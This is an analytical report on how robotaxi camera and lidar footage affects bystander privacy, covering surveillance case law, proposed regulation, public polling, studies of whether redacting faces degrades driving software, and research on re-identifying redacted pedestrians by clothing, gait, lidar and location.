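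The phone companies had gathered those records for their own business, as a robotaxi company does with its footage. Private collection therefore does not by itself defeat a constitutional claim, because the search occurs when the government obtains the data. The hypothetical fleet of 800 cars would pass someone who spent an hour a day outdoors about eight times a day, or 1,016 times in 127 days. That is about a twelfth of the number of points in Carpenter's records, but each of those points placed his phone only within an area of one-eighth to four square miles, while a camera image can place a person at a door.

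The court called its decision narrow and said it was not questioning "conventional surveillance techniques and tools, such as security cameras". One clip from one street corner looks much like ordinary security footage, and most known police requests to Waymo have been for something close to that. Every sighting of one person over a month would look much more like Carpenter's phone records.

The closest case about images came from Baltimore, where police hired a private contractor in 2020 to photograph about 90% of the city from planes for at least 40 hours a week. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a federal appeals court held by eight votes to seven that police access to the images was a search. The court reasoned that although the pictures showed people only as dots, officers could reconstruct their movements over days and use other records to identify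 them. But the city had contracted for these recordings as a police tool, whereas a robotaxi company films for its own purposes. The ruling also binds federal courts only in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, while Waymo does most of its driving in Arizona and California.

Whether camera tracking counts as a search can depend on how much the cameras cover. In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), the highest court in Massachusetts considered plate readers at the ends of two bridges to Cape Cod, which police had used to track a suspected drug dealer. The court found that four cameras were too few for this to be a search, but said that enough cameras in enough places could make it one. By that reasoning, a court might treat the same request differently for a fleet of 20 cars than for a fleet of 2,000, and a judge would need figures like those in the coverage formula to decide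 whether a fleet's coverage was broad enough.

None of these rulings stops a company from compiling the tracks. They also protect people less when the company volunteers footage to the police, although a court might treat the company as acting for the police if officers had asked for the footage or arranged its collection. The rulings don't protect people from a dishonest employee, a hacker or an advertiser. Supporters of collection limits can fairly argue that deleted footage is safe from all of them.

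### Teslas in China and Chinese cars in America

Governments have taken the danger of aggregated street footage more seriously when a foreign company holds it. In March 2021 news organisations reported that the Chinese military had barred Teslas from its compounds because of the cars' cameras. Elon Musk replied that Tesla would be shut down if it used its cars to spy in China or anywhere else. In 2022 authorities in Beidaihe, the seaside district where Chinese leaders hold a summer retreat, barred Teslas for two months. Because a fleet that passed regularly could reveal who came and went, officials did not need to show that a car had photographed anything secret.

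Tesla stored its Chinese data in China, and in April 2024 China's car industry association listed Tesla's locally made models among those that met data security requirements, which included removing identifying details from faces filmed outside the car. Some places then lifted their restrictions. Redaction and local storage helped Tesla regain access to sensitive places, although the restrictions had been more about national security than pedestrians' privacy.

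In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule banning the import and sale of passenger vehicles that contain certain connectivity or automated-driving software from companies tied to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. A ban on connectivity hardware follows for model year 2030. The rule also stops carmakers with such ties from selling new connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there. The department was worried that a foreign government could use the cars to collect data on Americans and their infrastructure, or take control of the cars remotely.

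The rule applies based on who supplies the technology and does not limit what the cameras record. A Chinese robotaxi that filmed a naval base every hour would alarm Congress, but an American one can film the same base, and a pedestrian's front door, whenever its trips take it past them. Worrying more about a hostile government than about a taxi company is reasonable, but an American company's archive would still be a target for foreign hackers, and the rule does not reduce its size.

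### Bills and city rules

Lawmakers have proposed many rules for self-driving cars since 2025, and most of them protect passengers, other road users or taxi drivers' jobs. The U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a House bill introduced in February, would require a company to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that its system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The bill would also require cars to detect pedestrians ("vulnerable road users" in the bill) and calls for a cybersecurity plan. None of its six section headings concerns images of pedestrians.

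The Auto Data Privacy and Autonomy Act, a Senate bill from December 2025, would require manufacturers to get customers' opt-in before collecting vehicle data and their explicit consent before selling or sharing it (Senator Lee's office, *Lee Bill Protects Car Owners from Data Harvesting*, 2025). As with Tesla's settings, the owner's consent would cover recordings of other people.

California has been more active, though it has largely overlooked outside cameras. *SB 1246* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance, describes a bill on remote staff, emergency response and police training for autonomous vehicles, which had passed the state Senate by 27 votes to 9. An earlier law on cameras inside cars, signed in 2023, shows what a collection limit could look like. The version described in the California Assembly's *SB 296* required images to stay in the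 car unless the owner agreed to their download or the manufacturer needed them for repairs or certain improvements. Applying the same limit to outside cameras would be difficult because the "improvements" exception would cover much of what developers want footage for, and passers-by cannot give consent.

Two Boston measures address fleet surveillance only indirectly. In October 2025 city councillors proposed banning robotaxis until a study of their effect on drivers' jobs was complete and then requiring a human operator in each car, the main conditions reported in Bloomberg Law's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025). Boston City Council's *Ordinance on Surveillance Oversight and Information Sharing* (2022) governs the surveillance technology and data that city agencies acquire. It could give the council a say if Boston's police wanted regular access to a company's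 footage, but it doesn't limit what the company films.

One proposal would even increase what the cars record. A New Jersey bill would require driverless cars to carry lidar as well as cameras, which would exclude Tesla's camera-only robotaxis (Popa, 2026, *New Jersey's robotaxi bill could ban Tesla over lidar*). Lidar may well make the cars safer, but legislators who treat sensors only as safety equipment are unlikely to ask how long companies keep the recordings.

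A law could limit tracking without restricting the cars' sensors. It could ban searches for individual bystanders without a warrant, require companies to delete routine footage before it leaves the car, or forbid them to store images taken near clinics, places of worship and protests. A robotaxi could easily follow the location rule because it always tracks its own position, but the company would need a list of sensitive places, and the rule could prevent it from keeping footage of crashes there. A ban on searches would be simpler to write but harder to check, because outsiders cannot see what employees type into a company's search tool.

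### What people say about being filmed

Recent surveys show widespread distrust of driverless cars but provide little evidence about bystanders. In June 2026 YouGov asked 1,053 Londoners how much they would trust the companies running autonomous passenger vehicles to collect and analyse their personal data. Only 17% said a great deal or a fair amount, while 73% said not very much or not at all, according to the Greater London Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026). But when the same people chose up to three main concerns about the vehicles, only 7% picked privacy, compared with 48% for emergencies and 41% for collisions.

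American polls point the same way. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 US citizens, 71% wanted more regulation. Asked to compare driverless taxis with ordinary ones, 26% named more privacy as an advantage and 15% named less privacy as a disadvantage. Those respondents were probably thinking about sharing a car with a driver, and the answers don't show how they would feel as pedestrians. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% of adults would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, but that question was also about passengers.

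Opposition to self-driving cars seems to soften as people become familiar with them. *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), from the San Francisco advocacy group GrowSF, reported that two-thirds of the city's voters supported the vehicles in July 2025 and that strong opposition had fallen from 35% to 16%. Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), which collected readers' comments rather than polling residents, reported that data privacy was still among the reasons for resistance in May 2026. Someone can support robotaxis and still want limits on their cameras, so neither result settles whether residents want those limits.

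Car owners rarely think about the people outside their cars. *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car* (2026) reports interviews with 16 drivers of cars with automated features, only three of whom raised specific privacy concerns. One of the three, a privacy researcher, worried that people did not realise they were "being recorded if they are near the car". The sample is too small to show how common that view is, but it suggests why relying on owners' consent is a poor way to protect bystanders.

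The most relevant survey is much older. In 2017, Bloom and colleagues asked 302 people in five American cities about what self-driving cars might record, and found overwhelming discomfort with recognising, identifying and tracking people and their vehicles. Just over half said they would spend more than five minutes on a website to opt out of the collection of identifiable data. Participants were responding to scenarios when few had seen a driverless car, and people often say they will do more to protect their privacy than they actually do. An opt-out for pedestrians would also have the same problem as a deletion request, because the cars would have to recognise the people who had opted out.

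## Whether redaction makes the driving software worse

Limits on collection would reduce the footage developers have, whereas redaction would only remove the faces from it. How much redaction would harm the driving software depends on whether a car redacts the live images it uses to drive or a company redacts only the stored recordings it uses to train the next version.

Few people propose redacting the live images. FM-Anonymize, the Munich system described earlier, takes about 3 seconds per frame, and a car at 30 miles an hour covers 40 metres in that time. Even a much faster method would add little privacy, because an unredacted image that the car discards within moments exposes people far less than an archived one.

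If the stored footage is redacted, the software learns from people with blurred faces but drives among people with unblurred ones. It might learn to recognize people by the blur and miss pedestrians without it. It might also fail to learn what a face can show about a pedestrian's next move. Researchers have tested several times whether blurring makes software worse at finding people, but have hardly tested whether it affects predictions of what they will do.

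### Training on redacted faces and testing on real ones

Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, deliberately reproduced this mismatch. They trained image-recognition software on original and redacted versions of the same pictures, then tested all the trained software on original pictures not used in training. They repeated each training run three times and averaged the scores, because results usually vary slightly between runs.

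Two of the three image collections come from cars. Cityscapes has 2,975 training images from European cities and BDD100K has 7,000. In both, the software had to find and outline people and vehicles. The third, COCO, has 118,287 everyday photographs, in which the software had to find people and mark keypoints such as eyes, shoulders and knees.

The scores run from 0 to 100 and rise when the software finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. An object counts as found only if the software's outline overlaps enough with the labelled one, and the researchers repeat the count with stricter and stricter overlap requirements. Many of the lost points come from outlines that are slightly off, so a score of 35 doesn't mean that the software misses 65 people in every 100. For keypoints, the researchers use the distance from the labelled position instead of overlap.

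Blurring faces made almost no difference on the driving images. The score for all objects went from 36.7 to 36.4 on Cityscapes and from 20.2 to 20.5 on BDD100K, and changes that small could easily be due to chance. The table gives the scores for people alone, with keypoint scores for COCO. "Painted" means that a generative model replaced the face or body.

| Images and task | People with a detected face | Original | Faces blurred | Faces painted | Bodies blurred | Bodies painted |
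|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, outlines | 25% | 35.0 | 34.9 | 35.0 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| BDD100K, outlines | 7% | 32.0 | 31.7 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 12.8 |
| COCO, keypoints | 64% | 65.2 | 53.5 | 60.6 | 4.4 | 15.6 |

After training on images with whole bodies blurred, the software could hardly find any pedestrians in the test images, because it had almost no clear pictures of them to learn from. This matters because hiding a recognisable coat or way of walking would mean redacting more than the head.

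Painted bodies recovered a little over half of the original score on Cityscapes. Adjusting their colours and brightness to match the scene added about one more point. Hukkelås and Lindseth blame the remaining gap on wrong guesses about people's poses, odd-looking bodies and figures that don't fit the rest of the picture. When they left people smaller than about 32 by 32 pixels unredacted, the score on BDD100K rose from 12.8 to 19.9. A company could make the same exception, but distant people would then stay as the camera recorded them.

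When the researchers removed people from the list of things the software had to find, training on painted bodies did not affect how well it found cars, buses, trucks, trains and motorcycles. It got worse at finding cyclists and bicycles, probably because they overlap with redacted people in the images. A developer who wanted footage only for recognising vehicles could therefore redact whole pedestrians with little loss of accuracy.

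### Few faces, and small ones

The good results for face blurring come from collections with few faces to blur. The researchers' detector found a face on only 687 of the 9,954 people in BDD100K, because most pedestrians were far away or facing another direction. The score for people on BDD100K fell by 0.3 points with blurred faces and by 0.6 with grey boxes over them. If the whole 0.3-point loss came from the 7% with a detectable face, their score would have dropped by about 4 points. This is only a rough guide because the score can't be split exactly between groups, but it shows how an average can hide a loss among the people nearest to the car.

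COCO has many more faces, and its keypoint score fell by nearly 12 points. The score for finding people also fell, from 55.7 to 50.3, so the software got worse at more than locating eyes and noses. Hukkelås and Lindseth think it probably learned to associate blur with human bodies. They also found a drop when they trained outlining software on COCO, which suggests that the difference comes from the pictures rather than the task. Painted faces reduced the keypoint loss to 4.6 points.

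Footage from newer cars may be more like COCO than BDD100K in this respect. Waymo's latest cameras record about 18 times as many pixels as a BDD100K image has. With sharper sensors, more faces are large enough in pixels to be redacted, and the training data includes more detail of each face.

Hukkelås and Lindseth also used old designs, from 2015 to 2017, and warn that others might respond differently. Klemp, Rösch and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test in *LDFA*, using Cityscapes and a newer design, Mask2Former, which had to assign every pixel to a category. They divided the number of pixels that both the software and the labels marked as a person by the number that either marked. The score was 0.818 after training on original images, 0.813 with blurred faces and 0.816 with faces generated by their own system.

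Scores for riders (people on bicycles and motorcycles) fell more, from 0.624 to 0.609 with blurring but only to 0.620 with painted faces. Cityscapes has about a tenth as many pixels of riders as of people on foot, and Klemp and colleagues conclude that the choice of redaction method matters more for rarely filmed groups. They give one score per method, with no repeat runs to show how much chance contributes. But chance is a less likely explanation because all three crude methods (blurring, pixelating and blanking out) did worse on riders than all three painting methods, and an earlier test by Zhou and Beyerer with a different model also found that painting did better than blurring or blanking. If redaction does affect rarely filmed groups more, children and wheelchair users may also be among the most affected, though neither team tested them.

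Most of the faces in Cityscapes were also small. Of the 3,765 that Klemp and colleagues' detector found, 3,214 covered less than 32 by 32 pixels and only eight covered 96 by 96 pixels or more.

Larger models are not clearly less affected by redaction. Zhou and Beyerer found that deeper networks coped better with painted faces, but Hukkelås and Lindseth found the reverse on COCO and no clear pattern on Cityscapes. These results are not a reliable guide to how the much larger models in current cars would respond.

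### Redacting before labelling

FM-Anonymize's 2026 results come from a different kind of test than the reassuring results on driving images, which they seem to contradict. Buettner and colleagues ran an existing keypoint model on their original images and took its confident predictions as the reference. They then ran the same model, without training anything on redacted images, on the redacted versions and scored how closely the two sets of predictions agreed.

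On the researchers' own recordings, agreement between the model's output on the original and redacted images scored 54.1 with blurred heads and 79.6 with painted heads. On PP4AV, the public test set, the scores were 39.9 and 68.3. The gap was wider for the five keypoints on the head, which scored 22.1 with blurring and 69.7 with painting on the researchers' own recordings. Because the scores measure agreement rather than accuracy, they would fall if the model misplaced an ear in the original and placed it correctly in the redacted copy. They also cover only people with redacted heads, which is one reason the effect looks so much larger than on Cityscapes.

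The test does show what could happen if a company redacted its footage and then labelled it automatically, as developers increasingly do. The labelling software would put many eyes, ears and noses in the wrong place, and the driving software would learn those errors. Labelling the originals first, as *BMD-45* did, avoids this, but the unredacted footage must then be kept until the labelling is done. If the car itself did the redaction, it would have to do the labelling first.

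Painted heads can also mislead the software by facing the wrong way. When Buettner and colleagues switched off the guidance that keeps the original pose, the painted heads looked just as realistic, but their direction was off by a median of 13.9 degrees on the team's own recordings, compared with 5.4 degrees for blurred heads and 3.3 for guided painted heads. Software trained on the unguided images would learn from pedestrians who seem to look in a different direction from the one they are walking in.

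In a reproduction, the painting method of Klemp and colleagues scored 94.3 for agreement, partly because it changed faces too little to hide who people were. Weak redaction may therefore partly explain why the 2023 test found only a small harm to training.

### What a face adds to predicting a crossing

Driving software has to predict what pedestrians will do as well as detect them. Uber argues for unblurred footage mainly because it expects blurring to hide eye contact and quick head turns. It mentions naturalistic studies of human drivers but names none. Even if drivers rely on faces, software may manage with other cues, such as a precise record of how someone has moved over the past second.

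*Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on those cues. It examines five models that predict crossings, using PIE, a collection of 1,841 encounters with pedestrians from six hours of daytime driving. Each model gets half a second of video and predicts whether the pedestrian will be crossing half a second later. Its four inputs are the box marking the person's position, the positions of their joints, a cropped image of them and their surroundings, and the car's speed.

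To measure how much the models relied on each input, the researchers shuffled that input between clips, so one pedestrian's picture might be paired with another's position and speed. The more accuracy fell, the more the models had relied on the shuffled input. On average, accuracy fell by 9.1% when the position box was shuffled, 5.1% for the car's speed, 4.7% for the image and 1.3% for the joints. A face can contribute only through the image and, to a lesser extent, the joints, so in these models it accounts for some part of the two smallest effects.

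*PIP-Net* (Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang, 2025) used a different method on a newer model, removing one input at a time. Accuracy fell by 8.6% without the box, 3.8% without the car's speed, 3.5% without the joints and 1.7% without the pedestrian's image. Body pose seemed to matter only in the last few frames before someone stepped out. That gives some support to Uber's account of a brief signal just before the step. But the joints include knees and shoulders as well as eyes and ears, so the effect may come from a lifted foot rather than the head.

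Neither study tested gaze on its own, and PIE's design could hide how useful gaze is. Azarmi and colleagues explain that each clip centres on the moment when the pedestrian and the driver are paying attention to each other. Most of the pedestrians have therefore already looked at the car, including many who then wait. Because nearly everyone has looked, gaze cannot separate those who cross from those who don't. It could still separate people who have noticed the car from those who haven't, and a developer would care most about the second group.

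Another problem is that a model given only the car's speed could often predict who would cross. Given one pedestrian who crossed and one who did not, it would rate the one who crossed as more likely to cross about 83% of the time, because a human was driving and had often already slowed down for that person. The models seem to have learned partly from the driver's reaction, which may itself have depended on the pedestrian's face. A driverless car has no human reaction to use, so it may need cues from the pedestrian more than these results suggest.

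The models also did poorly in situations where a better prediction would matter most. They got between 12% and 41% right in 17 clips where someone crossed while the car was accelerating, and between 21% and 46% right in another 28 where someone crossed while the car was turning on a green light. Clear faces might have helped, or these people might never have looked up. There are too few clips to tell, since with 17 a single prediction changes the result by almost 6 percentage points.

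### Eye contact and head turns

Uber's two examples need different amounts of detail. A human iris is about 12 millimetres wide. With the 1,500-pixel focal length assumed earlier, an iris 15 metres away would be 1,500 × 0.012 / 15 = 1.2 pixels wide, which is too small for software to tell where the eye is looking. Of the 892 pedestrians in the PIE test clips, only 59 were within 15 metres of the car. Cameras with four times as many pixels across the same view would put about 5 pixels on the iris, so eye contact could matter more with the newest sensors, or when a car is moving slowly towards someone at a crossing.

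At longer distances, the car usually has to brake before it could tell where anyone is looking. At 30 miles an hour, it covers 15 metres in little more than a second.

A turn of the head is much easier to detect, and it survives redaction better than Uber implies. Someone who glances from the pavement ahead to an approaching car turns their head by perhaps 60 to 90 degrees. Buettner and colleagues estimated head direction on blurred faces with a median error of less than 10 degrees, and painting reduced the error further. Some individual errors will have been much larger, and their model needs so much computation that it would be slow in a car. Still, a company that painted heads instead of keeping the originals would probably preserve most of the information in a head turn. It would lose the direction of the eyes, because the painted eyes may not point the same way as the originals.

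Face swapping might keep the eyes as well, since it puts another person's features on a pedestrian while trying to preserve expression and pose. *3PFS*, by Zhang, Zhang and Demiris, proposes such a method for footage from vehicles. In *Swapping Faces, Saving Features*, Farouk and Elias (2026) designed a five-stage version for the Egy-DRiVeS driving dataset, intended for models that predict crossings and walking paths. They compared two swapping models, Roop and Ghost-v2, and chose Roop as the better balance between privacy and usefulness. The comparison does not show whether a crossing predictor learns as much from swapped faces as from real ones.

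Two other results provide indirect evidence. Hukkelås and Lindseth cite research in which blurring faces significantly worsened software that recognises human actions in video, a task closer to predicting a crossing than outlining a body is. One version of PIP-Net, a crossing predictor, was trained on Waymo's public footage, in which faces are already blurred, using labels made by its developers. This suggests that a crossing predictor can learn from blurred footage, but without an unblurred copy of the same scenes, the developers could not measure how much blurring worsened its predictions.

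Another version of PIP-Net, trained on PIE, was right about 92% of the pedestrians there but only 73% of those in Waymo's front-camera footage. Blurring could explain part of the drop, but so could the night scenes, bad weather and different cities. The researchers point to poor lighting and partly hidden pedestrians.

### Models that learn to drive end to end

An end-to-end driving model plans a path directly from sensor data, without a separate, hand-designed step for detecting pedestrians. No published experiment seems to have trained one such model on redacted footage and another on the unredacted originals, then compared how they drove. The results for detection may not carry over, because an end-to-end model can use any regularity in the images. It could learn to use a pedestrian's glance even if no engineer thought to label it. It could also learn a false rule from redacted footage,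 such as slowing down for blurred patches.

Academic researchers already train many such models on nuScenes, a collection of images from Boston and Singapore with blurred faces and plates. Those models work, so this kind of training is possible with blurred images. But the nuScenes test images have blurred faces too, so a model that had come to depend on the blur would score well on them and might do worse on a real street.

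### An experiment that would settle it

A fair test of Uber's claim would start with several copies of a large set of unredacted recordings. One copy would keep the original faces, one would have blurred faces, one would have painted heads facing the same way as the originals, and one would hide only the eyes. The researchers would train the same model several times on each copy, then test every trained version on unredacted clips from streets not in the training data.

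Comparing models trained on each copy would separate the effects of eye contact and head direction. If the model trained without eyes did as well as the one trained on originals, eye contact would add nothing the software could use. If the model trained on painted heads matched the one trained on originals but the model trained on blurred heads did not, head direction would be the useful cue, and a company could get most of the benefit without keeping anyone's face.

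The choice of clips would matter as much as the training. The clips would have to include both people who looked at the car and people who never did. The researchers would have to withhold the car's speed, or end each clip before the driver reacted, so that the model could not copy the driver. They should also report results by distance, since any benefit from seeing faces ought to be largest close to the car.

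PIE has too few clips for a test to detect a modest difference in accuracy. If two models disagreed on 5% of clips and one was really 1 percentage point more accurate, a test would need about 4,000 clips to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, more than four times the 892 that Azarmi and colleagues used. Dangerous crossings are much rarer, so researchers would have to search for them in a company's archive or stage them with volunteers. University groups could still run an inexpensive first test by blurring the faces in PIE and retraining the five existing models, which would at least reveal a large loss of accuracy.

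A test of end-to-end models would have to measure how well they drive. Researchers could run each trained model in a simulator built from real recordings and count collisions, sudden braking and needless stops. Without the count of needless stops, a model that brakes for everyone near the kerb would look safe even though it would be useless as a taxi.

Outside researchers cannot run the full experiment because they lack the unredacted archive. Uber's partners have one, and Waymo and Tesla may too. These companies could also test a model trained mostly on redacted street footage and then on a smaller set of clear recordings of people who had agreed to take part. If that closed most of the performance gap between training on redacted and unredacted footage, a developer would struggle to argue that it needed strangers' faces.

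## Whether a redacted person can still be identified

Training on redacted footage protects a pedestrian only if the redaction hides who they are. The software has to find the pedestrian's face and cover it well enough that nobody can recognise it, and the rest of the recording must not identify them.

### When the software misses a face

An attacker needs only one clear picture, so the risk grows with the number of frames a person appears in. At FM-Anonymize's recall of 97.8%, someone who appears in 30 frames would have a 49% chance of being left unredacted in at least one, if misses were independent.

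In practice, successive frames barely differ, so software that misses someone in one frame will tend to miss them in the next. If it missed the same people every time, only 2.2% of people would have an uncovered face, but it would be uncovered in all 30 frames. The true share probably lies between 2.2% and 49%, and tests on single images cannot narrow that range. Researchers would have to follow each person through a recording and count how many people appear clearly at least once.

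Faces under the software's 8-pixel limit, which made up 58 of its 80 misses on PP4AV, would also stay uncovered in frame after frame until the car got closer, but they are so small that they add little risk. The people most at risk are those who are close to the car and partly hidden. The chance that a frame shows their face uncovered may be well above average.

### What a covered face still gives away

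Buettner and colleagues tested their redaction with ArcFace, a face-recognition model that turns pictures of the same person into similar lists of numbers. In one test, the attacker had the unredacted frames and tried to match each redacted face to its original. In the other, the attacker tried to match it to a clear picture of the same person from five frames later. The table shows how often ArcFace's first choice was right. All the faces were at least 20 pixels across.

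| Redaction | Matched to the original, team's recordings (225 faces) | Matched to the original, PP4AV (1,136 faces) | Matched to a later picture (118 faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 18.6% |
| Blurred | 4.0% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Painted head | 6.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| Older painting method | 64.9% | 78.5% | 18.6% |
| Guessing | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The older method is LDFA, a 2023 system by Klemp and colleagues, which the Munich team reproduced. In the reproduction, the detector missed 38 of the 225 faces, and ArcFace matched all 38. ArcFace also matched 57.8% of the faces that LDFA had repainted, although they looked realistic, so a realistic artificial face is not evidence that the original person is hidden. When LDFA painted from pure noise instead of a noisy copy of the original, ArcFace still matched 88.4% of a smaller set of 155 faces. The images ArcFace compared extended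 beyond the face, so hair and background probably helped it find matches.

Blurring did far better, and 20 of the 37 successful matches on PP4AV were of faces the software had failed to blur. But when the researchers applied a much lighter blur, ArcFace matched 49.8% of the faces in their own recordings and 57.0% of those in PP4AV. A law or company rule that only requires blurring would permit either strength.

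People with painted heads were somewhat easier to identify than people with blurred ones. Removing the guidance that preserves the original head direction reduced matches on the team's recordings from 6.2% to 4.4%. Preserving head direction, which helps driving software, may therefore also help an attacker slightly, at least when both pictures come from the same moment.

The test with later pictures is closer to a real attack. ArcFace matched three of the 118 blurred faces, and guessing would get three or more right about 8% of the time, so those matches may be luck. It also matched eight painted heads, which is too many to explain by luck. But ArcFace matched only 22 of the 118 people even without redaction, because the faces were small and often turned. The test is therefore weak evidence about large, sharp faces, which an attacker could easily recognise without redaction. FM-Anonymize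 blurs bigger heads more heavily, so a sharper camera should not leave much more detail in a blurred face.

Buettner and colleagues did not test software that identifies people from their surroundings, or the deblurring software mentioned earlier. ArcFace was trained on clear faces, so it is a weak test of blurring. In 2016 Richard McPherson, Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that neural networks trained on obscured pictures could recognise people in them. An attacker could make such training pictures by blurring photos of known people with FM-Anonymize's public code. The low match rates show that blurring defeats an ordinary face-recognition program, but not that it would defeat a determined attacker.

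### Clothes, body shape and gait

Even when a face is perfectly hidden, the rest of the person is visible. In *Generative Video Anonymization*, Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters with 50 clips of people from a public video collection. Their software took a clear picture of a person from the first part of one clip and tried to find that person in redacted versions of the last parts of all the clips. Random guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.

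| Redaction | Matched by general appearance | Matched by face | Matched by gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 98.4% | 83.0% |
| Face replaced | 97.5% | 22.4% | 76.6% |
| Whole person blurred | 78.7% | 68.2% | 61.7% |
| Whole person replaced | 24.5% | 4.9% | 42.6% |
| Whole person filled with grey | 6.1% | 4.1% | 21.3% |

Replacing the face greatly weakened face recognition but had no effect on matching by appearance. Even filling the whole person with grey left gait matching about ten times as accurate as guessing, probably because the outline still shows how the person walks.

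These figures overstate the danger in one respect. Each clip shows a person over a short time in the same clothes, and the software had only 50 people to choose from. An archive of street footage holds thousands of people, who change clothes from day to day. Results also vary with the type of footage. On video from camera glasses worn in a Vienna museum, the software matched only 29.4% of people by appearance before any redaction. Replacing their faces didn't change that share, so hiding the face made no difference to this kind of matching there either.

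Software can often still match people after their whole bodies have been replaced. *ReGenHuman* (2026) points out that clothing, tattoos and background remain when only the face is replaced, and describes a system designed to leave no original pixel of a person in the finished video. In Chen and colleagues' test, software still matched 63.8% of the people replaced by that system by their appearance and 70.2% by their gait. The system keeps a person's pose and sometimes their style of dress.

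Chen and colleagues did better by instructing the image generator to change the person's age, build, skin tone and clothes in each clip. They concede that no method that keeps a person in the video erases identity completely, because the movement they want to preserve is itself a clue. This is a problem for driving data because movement is what developers most want to keep. Hukkelås and Lindseth also found that training on painted bodies reduced accuracy.

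### What lidar alone reveals

Uber's notice says that data from lidar, radar and its other sensors "cannot be used to identify individuals". If that were true, a company could delete or redact the video and keep the point clouds without the risk of identifying bystanders.

Researchers have used lidar data to recognise people. *CALM-Net* (2025) describes ReID3D as the first system to do so, trained on 600 simulated people and then on outdoor scans of 320 real ones. ReID3D relies on height, body shape and gait. Its developers, Wenxuan Guo and colleagues, reported in 2024 that its top match was correct 94% of the time. Researchers have since tried similar matching on pedestrians and vehicles in the nuScenes and Waymo lidar collections, which were recorded during ordinary driving.

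These systems recognise a person they have scanned before, but they don't name her. That requires linking the scan to a known individual, which video can make possible. *Text-guided Feature Disentanglement for Cross-modal Gait Recognition* (2026) gives results for an earlier method, CL-Gait, on 1,050 people whom researchers had recorded with both cameras and lidar. When given a video of a person walking, the method's first choice of lidar recording was correct in 55.1% of attempts, and its success rate when matching lidar to video was 53.3%. Anyone with a video of the woman walking could therefore have a fair chance of finding her among hundreds of lidar recordings.

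Lidar scans of a face can also identify a person, though so far only at very close range. In *Face in the Beam*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) scanned 18 volunteers with a lidar unit made for cars and tried to match the scans to ordinary photographs. They kept ten of the volunteers out of the training data and mixed those people's photographs with pictures of several hundred others. When the software combined several scans, its ten best guesses always included the right person for two volunteers and never did for five others. Averages hide this variation, and bystanders cannot know how easily their own scans could be matched.

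The paper's figure of a correct first match 156 times as often as chance comes from simulated scans. The real volunteers stood 0.6 to 1 metre from the sensor, in controlled conditions. The unit's beams are about 0.2 degrees apart, which puts roughly 3,000 points on a face at 1 metre. The number of points falls with the square of the distance, so the same face would get about 30 points at 10 metres and three at 30 metres. A unit with beams four times closer together, both horizontally and vertically, would put 3,000 points on a face at 4 metres. Yang and colleagues did not test fewer than 1,000 points. Their result could apply to someone squeezing past a stopped car, but it does not show that lidar can be used to recognise faces across a street.

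Body and gait recognition work at greater distances but also have limits. The outdoor collection FreeGait recorded 1,195 people within 25 metres. *Walking Further* (2026) reports that scans of pedestrians become extremely sparse and noisy beyond about 30 metres, where most existing software struggles even to detect a person. Radar is coarser still, although Yang and colleagues cite work showing that a car's radar can pick up identifying patterns in how a person's limbs move. In published tests, such systems have been highly accurate only with small groups.

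Uber's sentence is therefore too strong. A single lidar sweep from a distance would rarely identify anyone, but several seconds of lidar data showing a person walking at close range can. This hardly matters for Uber's own archive, where the lidar accompanies unblurred video with the time and location attached. It would matter a great deal if a company redacted its video but kept the lidar, because the point clouds would still show the gait and build that the redaction was meant to hide.

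### How a few places and times single someone out

Place and time can identify a person even when their image shows nothing useful. Suppose that in a city of a million people, 100 leave a particular block of flats around 7.40 one morning and 100 enter a particular office building around 8.15. If the two groups were unrelated, the expected number of people in both would be 1,000,000 × (100 / 1,000,000)², or 0.01, so anyone who appears in both is almost certainly the only one. Neighbours who work in the same building make an overlap more likely than this calculation assumes, but another sighting or two will usually tell them apart.

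In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues tested this on the movements of 1.5 million people, taken from phone records. Although the records gave only the hour and the nearest phone mast, four points chosen at random were enough to single out 95% of the people. A background paper for the California Senate Judiciary Committee cites the result as a reason why trips may still be traceable after names are removed from the data. In the 2013 study, making the places or times ten times coarser reduced the share of unique people by only about a fifth.

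A camera on a car locates a person more precisely than a phone mast does, to within a few metres at a known second. But the comparison also overstates how easily an attacker could identify someone, because the phone company's records already linked each person's points. A fleet has separate pictures of unnamed people, perhaps only a few a year of any one commuter if it keeps little footage. An attacker would have to work out that four of those pictures show the same woman, and redaction makes that harder. The attacker would use clothes, build and gait to link the pictures, so imperfect body matching and precise locations are more dangerous together than either is alone.

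Even after a track has been singled out, naming the person takes outside information, such as an address register, a dated photograph on social media or a colleague who knows her routine. Very little is needed if a picture shows someone unlocking her own front door. Liu and colleagues found that the roads and buildings in a picture can reveal the city, so deleting the location tag may not hide where it was taken.

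### When redacted footage stops being personal data in Europe

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. Whether footage qualifies depends on whether anyone could identify the person by "the means reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, time and available technology. A recital lists singling a person out as one such means. In 2014, European privacy regulators suggested asking whether someone can still single out an individual, link separate records about her, or infer something about her. Blurring a face does not by itself settle any of these questions. A month of clips with recorded locations and clearly visible clothing would probably still allow all three, while footage of one blurred pedestrian on an unidentifiable stretch of road might allow none.

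The company's other files count as well. If it keeps the unredacted originals, it can look the woman up, so the redacted copy is still personal data in its hands. A company that redacts in the car and keeps nothing else has a better argument that its footage is anonymous, but it would still have to deal with clothing, gait and location. The answer can also change with technology, so footage that was anonymous before people could be recognised from lidar may no longer be.

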